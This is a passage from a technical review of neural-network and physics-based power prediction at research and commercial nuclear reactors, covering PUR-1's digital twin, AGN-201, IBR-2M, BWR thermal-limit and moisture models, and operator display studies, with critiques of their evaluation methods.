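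### A second power meter at AGN-201

Idaho State University's AGN-201 is the 5-watt teaching reactor whose simulation overestimated the rod worths. Two of its instruments measure power during operation, Channel 2 on a logarithmic scale and Channel 3 on a linear one. Palmer and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict Channel 2's readings. They simulated 180 runs with the point kinetics equations, varying the rod movements and the starting power, and added as much random noise as the real detectors have.

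They tested the network on recorded operation. A program first removed the data from before start-up was complete and after shutdown began, which excluded the near-zero readings that had distorted the averages at IEA-R1. The MAPE was 4.1 to 4.4 percent, depending on the factor used to correct the simulated reactivity, and the average error was 0.078 to 0.095 watts.

During training, one of the network's inputs imitated Channel 3. Palmer and colleagues included it in place of a useful temperature reading and report that it heavily influenced the predictions. Since both channels measure the same power at the same moment, this input already contained most of the information needed for the prediction.

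Above 15 milliwatts, random noise has a standard deviation of 1.72 percent in Channel 2 and 0.29 percent in Channel 3. If the channels agreed apart from that noise, using the Channel 3 reading as a prediction of Channel 2 would give an average error of about 1.4 percent. The real channels don't agree perfectly, so the error would be somewhat larger, but it might still be below 4.1 percent. The researchers do not report this comparison.

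To check how much the network relies on the duplicated input, the researchers could retrain it on the same 180 runs without Channel 3 and score it on the same recordings. The score should preferably count only the minutes after a rod moves, since almost any method does well while power is steady. If the error rose from 4 percent to 30 percent, the rod positions would have been contributing little, whereas a rise to only 5 percent would mean the network had learned something about how rods change power.

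Two simpler checks need no retraining. One is to raise the Channel 3 input by 10 percent and see whether the output also rises by 10 percent. This test revealed the copied thermometer in Brazil. The other is to freeze Channel 3 at its last value before the rod moves. This comes closest to the intended use, because an operator planning a move has no later readings.

Palmer and colleagues plan to remove the input. The network would then have no information about the starting power, so they propose dividing every power reading by the first one and having the network predict the ratio. They expect the correction factor for reactivity to matter more after that.

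The point kinetics equations themselves provide a simple baseline. Palmer, Ritter and colleagues (2024) compared them with recorded operation in *Creation Synthetic Data to Train a Digital Twin to Predict Reactor Operations*. With reactivity multiplied by 0.75, the equations reached an R² of 0.985 and an average error of 0.054. The network's R² was 0.984 to 0.986. The comparison is rough, because the recordings may differ and the researchers found the 0.75 by trial and error against real data. Still, these results give no evidence that the network improved on the equations that produced its training data.

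A network can be more accurate than the simulation it is based on if it also receives measurements. Riva, Introini and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sensing and Reliable State Estimation with Shallow Recurrent Decoders*, studied a 250-kilowatt reactor in Pavia, Italy, as it heated up from zero to full power. Their recurrent network uses recent readings from a few thermometers to estimate temperature and flow throughout the modelled region. Its typical error against recorded temperatures was 1.52 °C, compared with 1.85 °C for the fluid simulation. This improvement is useful, but it applies to estimates of present temperatures, not predictions of future power.

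Whether the duplicated input in Idaho counts as a fault depends on what the system is used for. *AGN-201 Digital Twin Concept of Operations* (Stewart, Ryan and Shields, 2024) describes a nuclear safeguards system that checks remotely whether the reactor is being run as its staff declare. Either channel can shut the reactor down if it reads more than 6 watts, so a disagreement between the two is worth catching. However, subtracting one reading from the other would catch most of the same disagreements.

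### Putting the equations into the loss at PUR-1

In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Solution of Point Kinetics Equations For Pur-1 Digital Twin*, Prantikos used a physics-informed network to solve the point kinetics equations for a start-up of Purdue's 10-kilowatt reactor and compared the result with a conventional numerical solution. He also extended the predictions 5, 10 and 15 seconds past the training interval, and they became less accurate the further they extended.

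The successor is Prantikos, Chatzidakis and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-informed neural network with transfer learning (TL-PINN) based on domain similarity measure*. Their network has one input, the time t, and seven outputs, which are the neutron density n and the six precursor groups Cᵢ. The loss has two parts:

L = w_f L_f + w_i L_i

L_f measures how badly the outputs violate the point kinetics equations. At each training moment, the program calculates the slopes of the network's seven curves exactly, by automatic differentiation, and compares them with the slopes that the equations require:

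R₀ = dn/dt − ((ρ − β) / Λ) n − Σ λᵢCᵢ

Rᵢ = dCᵢ/dt − (βᵢ / Λ) n + λᵢCᵢ, for i = 1 to 6

L_f = average over the training moments of (R₀² + R₁² + … + R₆²)

If the network's power curve is flat just after a rod has added reactivity, R₀ is far from zero and training pushes the curve upward.

L_i is the squared difference between the network's outputs at time zero and the true starting values, n₀ for the neutrons and βᵢn₀ / (λᵢΛ) for each precursor group. This term is necessary because a reactor with no neutrons and no precursors satisfies all seven equations at all times. Without L_i, a network that always output zero would have a loss of zero.

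The weights w_f and w_i balance the two parts at the start of training, so that neither swamps the other.

The loss as written has no term for measured or simulated power, so the network is only solving equations. In their later load-following work, Beja-Battais and colleagues added a separately weighted term for the average squared difference between the network's output and simulated values. Replacing the simulated values with plant records would let a network correct for small errors in the equations, which the Purdue version cannot do.

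Prantikos and colleagues tested the method on five simulated transients, labelled as 742 seconds long. In each one, reactivity stays high for about the first 200 seconds and falls to zero by about 500 seconds. The neutron density climbs to between 6 and 19 times its starting value, then declines to a steady level. The researchers trained each network at 32 moments of a transient and scored it at 127 others. The average error in neutron density was 0.33 to 0.61 percent, with isolated errors of about 6 percent.

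The transients, though, seem to be one-second surges with the time axis stretched. The starting reactivity is between 0.005 and 0.006, or 78 to 93 cents with the paper's delayed neutron fractions. In the point kinetics equations, 78 cents doubles power roughly every second, so 200 seconds of it would raise power far more than sixfold. Solving the equations over a single second gives a peak of about six times the starting level a third of the way through, as the paper reports for its smallest transient. The researchers explain that their software works with time scaled to run from 0 to 1, and that they made the reactivity about a hundred times larger than is typical at PUR-1 to suit that scale. A real ten-minute manoeuvre depends much more on the slow precursor groups, and it may be harder for such a network because the fastest and slowest processes involved are further apart in timescale.

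The network also has a basic limitation as an operator's tool, because once trained it describes only one transient. Its only input is time, and the reactivity schedule is part of the loss function, so any other rod movement requires new training. Training took 63 to 73 seconds on an ordinary PC.

Transfer learning shortens training. The researchers started from the weights of a network they had already trained on another transient, instead of from random weights. Training on a new transient then usually took 3,000 to 18,000 steps instead of about 95,000, and 2 to 10 seconds instead of more than a minute. The average error rose a little, to between 0.41 and 0.87 percent. Part of the speed-up came from letting the pre-trained networks stop training at a loss about ten times higher.

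In one case, the pre-trained network needed no further training. But the losses reported for this case are identical to those for the transient it was originally trained on, so the researchers may have tested it on the wrong curve.

Training for a new transient takes fewer steps when it starts from a network trained on a similar one. Prantikos and colleagues measure similarity with the Hausdorff distance between the two power curves, the largest gap between any point on one curve and the nearest point on the other. This distance accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the number of training steps when the earlier transient was larger than the new one, and 57 percent when it was smaller. They suggest that an operator could use the distance to choose among stored networks. But calculating it requires the power curve of the new transient, which is what the operator wants to predict. Comparing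 the planned reactivity schedules would be more practical.

Even two seconds is slow for this problem, because a conventional solver handles the point kinetics equations in milliseconds. The researchers used such a solver to produce the reference curves. Transfer learning would be more valuable where the conventional calculation takes hours, or where a network pre-trained on simulations could adapt to a real reactor from a few recordings. The researchers left such adaptation to future work.

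Purdue University's public account of the work, *Engineers develop faster, more accurate AI algorithm for improving nuclear reactor performance*, credits the algorithm with "99% accuracy" and describes the study as using measurements from PUR-1, but the 99 percent is agreement with a numerical solution of the equations. The reactor supplied the physical characteristics for the model, and the delayed neutron data came from a simulation of its core.

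Later work at Purdue is mostly conventional. The live digital twin that Theos and colleagues describe uses point kinetics to estimate power during changes. Researchers elsewhere have taken physics-informed networks beyond models that treat the core as a single point. Zhang and colleagues mention one for the neutron diffusion equations, which describe how neutrons spread through a core. The load-following network of Beja-Battais and colleagues removes the worst limitation of the Purdue design, the need to retrain for a new schedule, by taking the day's turbine schedule as an input. The evidence for this network also comes from simulations.

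### Ten seconds' warning at IBR-2M

IBR-2M, in Dubna, Russia, produces neutrons in bursts. The core can sustain a chain reaction only when two rotating reflectors pass in front of it at the same moment, which happens five times a second. Each burst lasts about 200 millionths of a second and reaches 1,830 megawatts. This design makes the reactor very sensitive to small changes in reactivity. Its fluctuations are about 15 times larger than those of a power reactor and leave little margin below the emergency shutdown level.

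In *NARX neural prediction of oscillational instability at the IBR-2M reactor*, Dima, Dima and Mihailescu (2022) tried to predict swings in the reactor's power 5 to 10 seconds ahead. Start-up takes about an hour, during which an automatic regulator raises the power. When the regulator reaches the end of its range, a metal block moves back one step, the regulator returns to the middle, and the cycle repeats. Power tends to become unstable around these steps.

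They first smoothed the power signal by fitting a cubic curve to a moving window of readings. The slope of that curve shows how fast the underlying power is rising or falling, and it is the quantity they forecast. NARX stands for a nonlinear autoregressive network with exogenous inputs, and its general form is

y(t + h) = f(y(t), y(t − 1), …, u(t), u(t − 1), …)

Here y is the slope, h is the forecast horizon and u stands for the outside influences, including the position of the block, the action of the regulator and the phase between the two reflectors.

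A smoothing window centred on the present includes readings from the next few seconds, which would leak the answer into the forecast's inputs. Dima and colleagues describe averaging over a window that ends at the present, which avoids the leak as long as they treated every input that way.

The test is better designed than most. The network was trained on five start-ups recorded in 2014, 2016 and 2019, then tested on a whole start-up from 2019 that was left out of the training data. The results are hard to judge because the paper shows them only as graphs. The researchers write that the network can "predict partially" how power changes in the unstable periods, "with some latency". They describe the rest of the record as more chaotic, with no evident correlations that could support a forecast.

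Latency is a bad sign in a forecast. A rule that simply repeats the present slope produces a curve with exactly the right shape, ten seconds late, and on a graph covering several minutes it looks convincing. One number would separate the network from that rule:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the network / mean squared error of repeating the last value)

A skill of 0 means the network adds nothing, and 1 means its predictions are perfect. The researchers could calculate the skill from the data they used for their graphs.

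The researchers would also need to count false alarms. They chose the training data so that 40 percent of it came from unstable periods. If 40 percent of moments are unstable, a detector that catches 80 percent of them and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of normal moments will be correct in 84 percent of its alarms. If only 5 percent are unstable, as might be the case over a whole start-up, only 30 percent of its alarms will be correct, and a crew would soon start to ignore them.

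Even a good network might have trouble predicting some of the swings. They appear around the time the block moves, and the block moves for at most four seconds at a time, so it may still be stationary ten seconds before a swing. The network could predict the block's next step from the regulator nearing the end of its range, but it would be simpler to include the planned movement as an input.

Dima and colleagues report a "much better result" for the forecast after adding one more description of the reflectors' phase. The improvement fits the physics, since the reflectors are a major source of reactivity changes in this reactor. But the team appears to have chosen the better version by comparing both on the same start-up, so the improved version still needs to be tested on a new start-up.

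## Predictive models running beside an operating reactor

Unlike models tested on recorded data, which have no time limit, the models that run alongside Purdue University's reactor have one second to turn each new batch of readings into estimates on a screen. The laboratory's earlier neural networks approximated the point kinetics equations, but in the live system Theos and colleagues use the equations themselves to predict power. They use a neural network to estimate the neutron flux at a million points in and around the core.

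Some commercial plants also use neural networks to predict how their cores will behave, mainly to plan fuel cycles months or years ahead.

### From the sensors to the screen

The staff of PUR-1 replaced its analogue controls with digital ones in 2019, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). It is the only NRC-licensed reactor in the US with entirely digital instrumentation and controls. True Miller, the reactor's supervisor, says the old instruments measured power to within perhaps 5 percent, while the new ones resolve a fraction of a watt.

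The readings take this route:

1. Sensors feed a digital controller that monitors and controls more than 2,000 parameters.
2. The controller sends its readings to a historian, a server that stores them.
3. The historian forwards them to the digital twin. A data diode, which lets information pass in only one direction, keeps the twin from sending anything back.
4. A program fills gaps in the readings, removes outliers and filters out noise.
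5. The models run, and a display shows their estimates next to the measured values.

Theos and colleagues cite a classification in which a digital twin must also send information back to the physical system, while a model that only receives data is a "digital shadow". By that definition, the Purdue system is a digital shadow of the reactor, because it sends information back only to a test rig in the reactor pool, called CERVEROS, which has its own controller. A motor on the rig moves an auxiliary rod containing indium foils, which slightly changes the reactivity. The reactor's detectors register the effect, but the rig has no connection to the reactor's controls. When the display recommends an action, the operator can try it on the auxiliary rod, where a bad recommendation can do little harm.

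### Which model predicts what

The point kinetics equations predict power from the rod positions, the measured worth of each rod and the temperatures. When power readings are missing, the Kalman filter that estimates the precursors can also estimate power until the next reading arrives.

The same filter can detect suspicious readings. The program squares the difference between a reading and the filter's prediction, divides by the variance expected from noise, and can raise an alarm if the result exceeds 3.84. Healthy readings exceed that threshold 5 percent of the time, which would cause about three false alarms a minute at one reading per second. The researchers therefore add a margin to the threshold and track how often alarms occur over a longer period.

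A second model estimates the multiplication factor, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. It equals 1 when the chain reaction exactly sustains itself. A detailed simulation of the core takes far too long to calculate this live, so the researchers ran it in advance for many rod positions and fitted a Gaussian process to the results. Gaussian process regression predicts a new case from the known cases, giving the most similar ones the most influence. The default version measures the similarity of two sets of rod heights, x and x′, as

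s(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / (2σ²))

where σ is a length that sets how quickly similarity fades. If σ is 5 centimetres, two settings that differ by 1 centimetre in one rod have a similarity of 0.98, and two that differ by 10 centimetres have a similarity of 0.14. The method also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. (The researchers tried two other similarity formulas. One goes by the name "neural network kernel", but it is not a neural network, and it was the least accurate of the three.)

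Theos and colleagues report an R² of 0.9988 and a typical error of 0.0097. Together, these figures imply that the predicted quantity has a standard deviation of 0.28, which is far too large for the multiplication factor itself but about right for a quantity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the typical error is about 1 percent of the factor's range. If the range is 0.05, the error is 0.0005, or about 6 cents, because one dollar at PUR-1 is 0.0075. This is accurate enough to show an operator roughly what each rod does, but not to forecast power a minute ahead. An error of 0.0097 in the unscaled factor would exceed one dollar and make the model useless, because it could not distinguish a steady reactor from one that prompt neutrons alone could sustain.

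The neural network takes the heights of the three control rods and the auxiliary rod, and returns the neutron flux on a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points. It first produces a coarse block of 25 × 25 × 25 points and then doubles the resolution twice. The researchers trained it on the logarithm of the flux so that a few high peaks would not dominate. The training data came from about 2,500 runs of the core simulation. The researchers cut each run from two hours to 18 minutes with little loss of accuracy, but the runs would still take a month if done one after another.

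The network was also tested on the real reactor, with more than 60 gold foils placed at the core boundary. After the reactor ran, the flux at each foil was calculated from how radioactive the gold had become.

| Prediction | Method | Compared with | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power, offline | Point kinetics | Recorded power | 6.89% |
| Power, live | Point kinetics, fed by other models | Measured power | 9.2% |
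| Neutron flux | Neural network | Core simulation | 3.62% |
| Neutron flux | Core simulation | Gold foils | 6.75% |
| Neutron flux | Neural network | Gold foils | 17.81% |
| Pool temperature | Fluid simulation | Earlier measurements | 1.37% |

The network's error is almost five times as large when measured against the foils as when measured against the simulation. The simulation's error explains part of this, but the two errors, 3.62 and 6.75 percent, add up to only about 10 percent. The rest probably comes from the location of the foils. The network's largest errors, up to 70 percent, are near the rods, the neutron source and the edges of the grid, where low flux inflates the percentages. A test against the simulation alone would have missed most of the error at the foils.

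The average temperature difference of 1.37 percent is less impressive than it looks. In the earlier measurements, the water near the pool's surface warmed from 26.2 to 27.2 °C over five hours. If the researchers calculated the percentage in degrees Celsius, the difference is more than a third of a degree. A constant guess of 26.7 °C would have been off by only about a quarter of a degree on average.

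### One second per update

The twin has to finish each update within a second to keep pace with the reactor's controller. For information that goes to an operator, the time needed is

t_total = t_transmission + t_models + t_display

When one model needs another's output, their times add up. When models run in parallel, only the slowest chain counts.

In separate tests, fetching a key and then encrypting, sending and decrypting up to 2,000 signals took 390 milliseconds on average, leaving 610 milliseconds of the available second for everything else. Point kinetics and the Gaussian process always finished in time during the live test, but the flux estimate sometimes did not. The network was fast enough, but drawing its million values as a three-dimensional picture caused the delay. Theos and colleagues suggest redrawing the picture less often, which would solve the problem without affecting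 the other models.

The live test used the ordinary connection, and the researchers subtracted the 390 milliseconds from the time limit afterwards. Because 390 milliseconds is an average, some encrypted updates would leave less than 610 milliseconds.

The fluid simulation is much slower and takes about 100 seconds per run. When a run finishes, the operator sees how temperatures have changed since it began and how they should change over the next 100 seconds. If the operator moves a rod during a run, the system starts a new one. When rod movements are frequent, the temperature forecast may therefore always lag behind the latest action, but temperatures in this pool change slowly enough that the lag matters little.

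Theos and colleagues aimed to forecast ten seconds ahead, long enough to evaluate a recommendation before acting on it. The operator starts a prediction by entering a rod movement before making it, so a delay of two or three seconds would do no harm. The one-second limit is more important for tracking a change in progress, and most important when a program moves a rod without waiting for a person.

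### Two full operating cycles

For the live test, operators took PUR-1 from zero to 10 percent power, then to 65 percent and back to zero, and repeated the sequence. They moved the strongest rod only for start-up and shutdown, used the second rod to change power, and used the regulating rod to correct small drifts. Predicted power differed from measured power by 9.2 percent on average, just within the researchers' target of 10 percent. An error of that size equals about 6 percent of full power when the reactor is at 65 percent power, and about 1 percent when it is at 10 percent.

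The researchers attribute the error mainly to rod worth curves that may be slightly wrong and to errors passed from one model to the next. The first explanation is plausible, since biased rod worths also caused errors in the point kinetics predictions for the Idaho State reactor. But they don't separate the two causes, and the periods near zero power may have inflated the average.

They also do not compare the predictions with a simple rule, such as repeating the last reading, or report the error at ten seconds separately from the error in the estimate of present power. If power is rising by 0.5 percent of its current value every second, which is about the rate at which the point kinetics model switches on automatically, that rule would give a value about 5 percent too low after ten seconds. When power is steady, the rule would be almost exactly right. The point kinetics model should be much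 more accurate than the rule during a fast change, but an average error of 9.2 percent over the whole cycle can't confirm this.

Theos and colleagues conclude that validating a model offline is not enough. A model fitted to past or simulated data becomes unreliable when the reactor enters conditions that those data did not cover, and live readings contain noise and interruptions that the developers may not have allowed for. On the test rig, for example, the ultrasonic position sensor picked up reflections from nearby objects, and the researchers had to move it and smooth its readings. They recommend checking models regularly against new operating data and recalibrating or retraining them when necessary.

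The increase in power error from 6.89 percent offline to 9.2 percent live is weak evidence for this conclusion, because the two tests used different periods of operation and the live system had more models feeding into one another. The rescaled power sensor at IEA-R1 is a stronger example.

The live test measured the models' accuracy and speed, but not whether the display helped anyone operate the reactor better.

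### Moving a rod at PUR-1 from Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) reports that researchers adjusted PUR-1's power from Idaho, automatically and in real time. The laboratory worked with Purdue and the University of Illinois. The system connected computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia.

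The system first used an ordinary digital control loop to calculate movements of an auxiliary control rod and send the instructions to the rod. The researchers then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results. The system smoothed out small fluctuations and held power steady without anyone at the reactor moving a control rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override anything the remote system did throughout.

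The demonstration therefore automated fine adjustment around a steady power. The announcement does not describe an automatic start-up, a large change of power or an automatic shutdown. It also contains no figures for the size of the fluctuations, the length of the test or the delay between the sites. The delay would be especially interesting because automatic control requires a trip in each direction:

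t_total = t_to the models + t_models + t_back to the rod

If both trips took 390 milliseconds, only 220 milliseconds of the one-second limit would remain for the models.

It is also unclear how much the learning model contributed. Idaho National Laboratory does not report whether the reinforcement learning model did better than the control loop that preceded it, and a simple controller may well be enough for small fluctuations. Theos and colleagues describe two other ways to control the auxiliary rod. A PID controller chooses each movement from the gap between measured and desired power, somewhat like a thermostat, and needs no forecast. Model predictive control forecasts the reactor's response to possible movements and picks the best one that stays within limits on power, reactivity and the rate of change. Further experiments are likely, as Chatzidakis (2026) said in a March presentation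 that a Purdue-led project aims to validate semi-autonomous control by experiment at PUR-1.

### Predicting the limits of a commercial core

Neural networks have come into more regular use at boiling water reactors, where water boils in the core and the steam goes directly to the turbine. To protect the fuel, operators must keep the core within several thermal limits, including a cap on the heat produced per unit length of fuel rod. Engineers check these limits with a core simulator when they plan a fuel cycle. During the cycle, a monitoring system corrects the simulator's results with readings from neutron detectors in the core, and the corrected values often differ from the planned ones.

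This gap varies within a cycle and from one cycle to the next. If engineers leave too little margin for it, operators may have to rearrange the rods or reduce power unexpectedly, and if they leave too much, the plant pays for fuel it did not need.

Tunga, Mueterthies and Nistor (2026), in *A Methodology for Thermal Limit Bias Predictability through Artificial Intelligence*, trained a convolutional network to correct a simulator's planned values. The network takes the simulator's three-dimensional maps of power and of closeness to the thermal limit, and returns a corrected map. The data came from 11 fuel cycles at one operating reactor. In each of five tests, they held back one of the five most recent cycles and trained on the others.

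| Test cycle | Average gap, simulator | Average gap, network | Largest gap, simulator | Largest gap, network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| C | 3.9 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| D | 5.1 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| E | 4.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 4.0 |

(Gaps at the most heavily loaded point in the core, as a percentage of the limit.)

The network reduced the average gap by 72 percent and the largest gap by 52 percent. The largest gap matters more for safety margins because engineers have to leave room for the worst moment of a cycle, when the network could still be wrong by 3 to 5 percent of the limit.

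Holding back whole cycles avoids the leakage of a random split, but most of the tests were not true forecasts, because the training data included later cycles that share some fuel with the one held back. Cycle E was still in progress at the time, so its test comes closest to real use, and there the average gap fell by 82 percent. The researchers compare the network only with the uncorrected simulator. It would also be useful to compare it with a simple correction, such as subtracting the average gap of the previous cycles.

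Tunga and colleagues work for Blue Wave AI Labs, which sells the technology, and they report that a variant is in commercial use at an operating reactor. The IAEA gave its 2025 award for AI to Blue Wave and two nuclear operators, Constellation and Southern Nuclear, for their work on forecasting thermal limits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*. Constellation engineers also co-wrote papers on thermal limits and moisture carryover at a 2025 conference, according to the programme published by the American Nuclear Society (2025).

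Constellation has also tried Blue Wave's tools on sensors. The U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024) describes trials at the Peach Bottom and Limerick plants that began in 2022. In 2023, Blue Wave identified detectors at Limerick 2 that seemed to have drifted, and the plant took them out of service. Staff confirmed at the next calibration that the readings had been wrong. This is good evidence because the network's diagnosis came before the check, although the department does not report how many healthy detectors the tool flagged or how many faulty ones it missed.

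### Water in the steam

Moisture carryover is another problem at boiling water reactors. Separators and dryers remove most of the water from the steam, but some droplets reach the turbine. They wear away metal and carry radioactive material such as cobalt-60 out of the reactor, which exposes maintenance workers to more radiation.

Ordinary engineering models do not predict moisture carryover well. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *BWR Moisture Carryover*, higher power levels and new fuel arrangements increased the moisture in ways that analysts had not foreseen, and the laboratory's researchers turned to past operating data instead. Wang, Longman and colleagues published early work on this approach with the power company Exelon in *Machine-Learning Analysis of Moisture Carryover*.

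By 2020, nuclear sites were using neural networks to predict moisture carryover, according to *Improving Moisture Carryover Predictions Using a Neural Network Model* (2020) from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute. The networks take results from a core simulator, including each fuel bundle's power and the proportion of steam leaving it. Engineers can use them during a cycle to see the effect of a change in operation, or before a cycle to compare fuel arrangements and rod patterns. A plant needs data from at least three past cycles, which takes six years to collect if it refuels every two years.

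EPRI estimates that a site could save up to $5 million per two-year cycle, for an initial cost of less than $1 million. Blue Wave projects that its tools could save nearly $80 million over three years across all 32 US boiling water reactors, or about $2.5 million per reactor. Both figures are expected savings, and EPRI gives no accuracy figures for the moisture networks.

EPRI also warns that a change in how a plant operates can take it outside the conditions a network can predict. Constellation's *Investigating Moisture Carryover Behavior on Current and Power Uprate Operation* (2026) reports that moisture still limits the company's fuel planning and its plans to raise the power of its reactors. At the higher power, a network trained on past cycles would have to predict moisture outside the range of its data. EPRI's remedy is to retrain the network repeatedly, but measurements at the new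 power will exist only after the plant reaches it.

The thermal-limit and moisture networks show that plants will rely on a neural network's predictions when engineers have time to check them and the monitoring system still measures how close the core is to its limits. However, neither type of network predicts where power will settle after a rod movement.

### Assistants that search documents

Most reports of AI adoption at American reactors concern software other than predictive models. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum as reporting that companies had offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year and that most had accepted. The main example is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which helps staff find and use documents. The company Atomic Canyon developed it with three industry organizations, and Axios' *The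 nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported in August that it was about to become available across the US fleet.

NIVA has two parts, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. One answers questions using regulations, industry guidance and technical reports. The other finds accounts of similar events at other plants. A third, for troubleshooting, is still in development. An operator could ask NIVA how other plants have dealt with a stuck rod, but NIVA can't calculate how the rod will affect power because it has no model of the core.

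The Purdue display includes a similar assistant, which searches operator logs, technical specifications and procedures, and shows the passages it used. The assistant can also use live data, but the power forecast comes from the point kinetics model.

Atomic Canyon does not present NIVA as a step toward automatic operation. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum report, quotes the company's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, as saying he expects people to remain involved in running nuclear plants for a very long time. He does not want machines to make decisions that could affect a plant's operation.

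## Experiments with operators who see predictions

Testing a model alone does not show whether operators will ignore its forecasts, misread them, or follow them when they are wrong. No published experiment appears to have had licensed operators use a neural network's power forecast during load changes. In the closest one, more than 30 years ago, operators at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) research reactor previewed power changes on a computer display. In other experiments, students saw predicted alarms, or licensed crews tried software that detects faults.

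### Four uses for a forecast

*Computerized operator support systems to aid decision making* (2015) proposes advisory software that would help reactor operators notice and diagnose faults while they still have ample time to correct them. A power forecast could also give operators more time. They might use it to preview a planned rod move, get a warning before power reaches a limit, spot a gap between expected and measured power, or compare possible actions.

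Previewing is closest to what operators already do in their heads. Researchers at MIT and the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory studied how people control a reactor. In *Human approach to process control and the provision of predictive information*, they concluded that the essential step is building and maintaining a mental model that predicts the plant's response. They suggested computer models that run faster than real time, so that operators could check a decision before acting on it.

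A preview depends on assumptions about everything else that will happen. Warner's early report for NASA, *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, describes a display for which a computer repeatedly runs a fast model of the controlled system, using assumptions about future control inputs and disturbances. For a rod move, the assumptions might be that the rod stops after the planned distance, the boron stays constant and the turbine load follows its schedule. If the grid operator then asks for a different load, the preview no longer matches the actual manoeuvre.

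A warning converts the forecast into the time left before a limit is reached. *Prediction of Remaining Trip Time in Nuclear Power Plants* (Oh, Park and Na, 2023) aims to predict how long a crew has before an automatic shutdown. Suppose power is at 95 percent, the limit is 100, and power is rising by 0.5 points a minute. The crew has 10 minutes at that rate, 8.3 minutes if the true rate is 0.6, and 12.5 if it is 0.4. An operator could get the same answer by laying a ruler along the trend line. A network improves on this estimate only if it can predict that the rise will slow as the fuel warms or speed up as xenon disappears.

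Çağlar, Ayaz and colleagues compared expected and measured power in *An Intelligent Monitoring System for Electric Power Variation*, using records from Borssele, a Dutch pressurized water reactor. They trained three networks on 44 plant signals recorded while electrical output rose from 200 to 480 megawatts. Each network learns to reproduce its input signals, so a large mismatch suggests a pattern that was absent from its training data. In November 2001, staff rinsed the condenser, which changed the plant's power for about four hours. The training data included no such operation, and all three networks showed a deviation.

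The researchers note that a network can detect a deviation but cannot explain it, so they want to pair it with an expert system. The crew at Borssele presumably already knew about the rinsing, and a tool that flags every deliberate but unfamiliar action would soon become a nuisance.

Comparing actions takes the most computing. Kim, Bae and Lee (2023), in *Strategy to coordinate actions through a plant parameter prediction model*, combined a prediction model with reinforcement learning to coordinate actions during plant start-up. An operator can compare two or three predicted curves by eye, but if there are hundreds of possible plans, a program has to rank them first. The operator then sees a recommendation, which is harder to check than a curve.

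Kim and colleagues belong to a group in Ulsan, South Korea, that has worked for years on predicting how a plant responds to an operator's action. Bae and Lee (2019), in *Framework for Operator Manipulation Validation System using Plant Parameter Prediction*, proposed using such predictions to check what operators do in an emergency. Bae, Ahn and Lee (2020), in *Comparison of Multilayer Perceptron and Long Short-Term Memory*, compared how a feedforward network and a recurrent one make these predictions. The group continued this work in *Real-time prediction of nuclear power plant parameter trends following operator actions* and expected that its model might help crews cope with human errors and diagnose accidents. More recently, Jung, Bae and Lee have worked on predicting several key variables at once, further ahead. The group's work is mostly about emergencies, when operating the wrong valve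 can do more harm than moving a control rod slightly late. Experiments with people are needed to show whether operators make fewer errors when they see the predictions.

### A screen for one load change

Suppose a crew is raising power from 70 to 80 percent over ten minutes and has set itself an upper limit of 82 percent. Four minutes into the change, a screen might look like this:

| Part of the screen | What the operator sees |
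| --- | --- |
| Present power | 74.0 percent, at the end of a solid line covering the past 20 minutes |
| Forecast | A shaded band that widens to the right and covers 78.8 to 81.6 percent six minutes from now |
| Limit | A fixed line at 82 percent |
| Assumed actions | Rods out by another 12 steps, boron unchanged, turbine load rising to 80 percent |
| Model status | All inputs present, conditions similar to the training data, last six-minute forecast 0.5 points too low |

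The middle of the band is 80.2 percent. If the screen showed only that value, the crew would seem to have 1.8 points to spare. The top of the band is 81.6 percent, only 0.4 points below the limit. If the band contains 90 percent of outcomes and the rest fall equally often above and below it, one change in 20 will end above the band.

The status line shows when the crew should not use the forecast. If the steam flow sensor fails, the line should show that the input is missing and the band should disappear, since a band based on a guessed value would look as convincing as one based on a measured value. Present power stays on the screen because it comes from the plant's own instruments. A French crew would need a second, similar panel for the axial power difference, with its own band and limits.

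Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017), in *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, asked licensed crews at Idaho National Laboratory about displays with some of these elements. The operators strongly preferred trend lines to bare numbers, because with a line they don't have to remember earlier values. They also warned that too many trends lead to "death by information", and wanted details in windows that open only on demand. However, they wanted the warning area always visible, so that they could see the system was running even when it had found nothing.

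Some operators wanted to set the axis limits on small charts that rescaled automatically. This could matter a good deal for a power forecast, because an automatic axis can make a 0.2-point wobble look as tall as a 10-point rise. The operators also found black and purple trend lines hard to tell apart, and they strongly disliked a nearly colourless design that designers had meant to reduce distraction by reserving colour for important information.

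One of the Idaho prototypes replaced a faulty reading with an estimate and displayed a message about the change. That may work for a broken turbine sensor, but on a power display it would remove the measurement an operator needs to check the forecast. The measured and predicted values should therefore stay separate.

### Power changes at MIT

*Design, installation, and initial use of a smart operator aid* (Bernard, Lau and colleagues, 1992) describes a predictive display for the licensed staff of MIT's 5-megawatt research reactor. Before adjusting power, an operator could see the expected consequences of a planned control action. The researchers reasoned that people can control a reactor only as well as they can anticipate its response, and that a delayed, non-linear or counter-intuitive response is difficult to anticipate. They found that operators had to learn how to use the predictions,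 but their performance improved.

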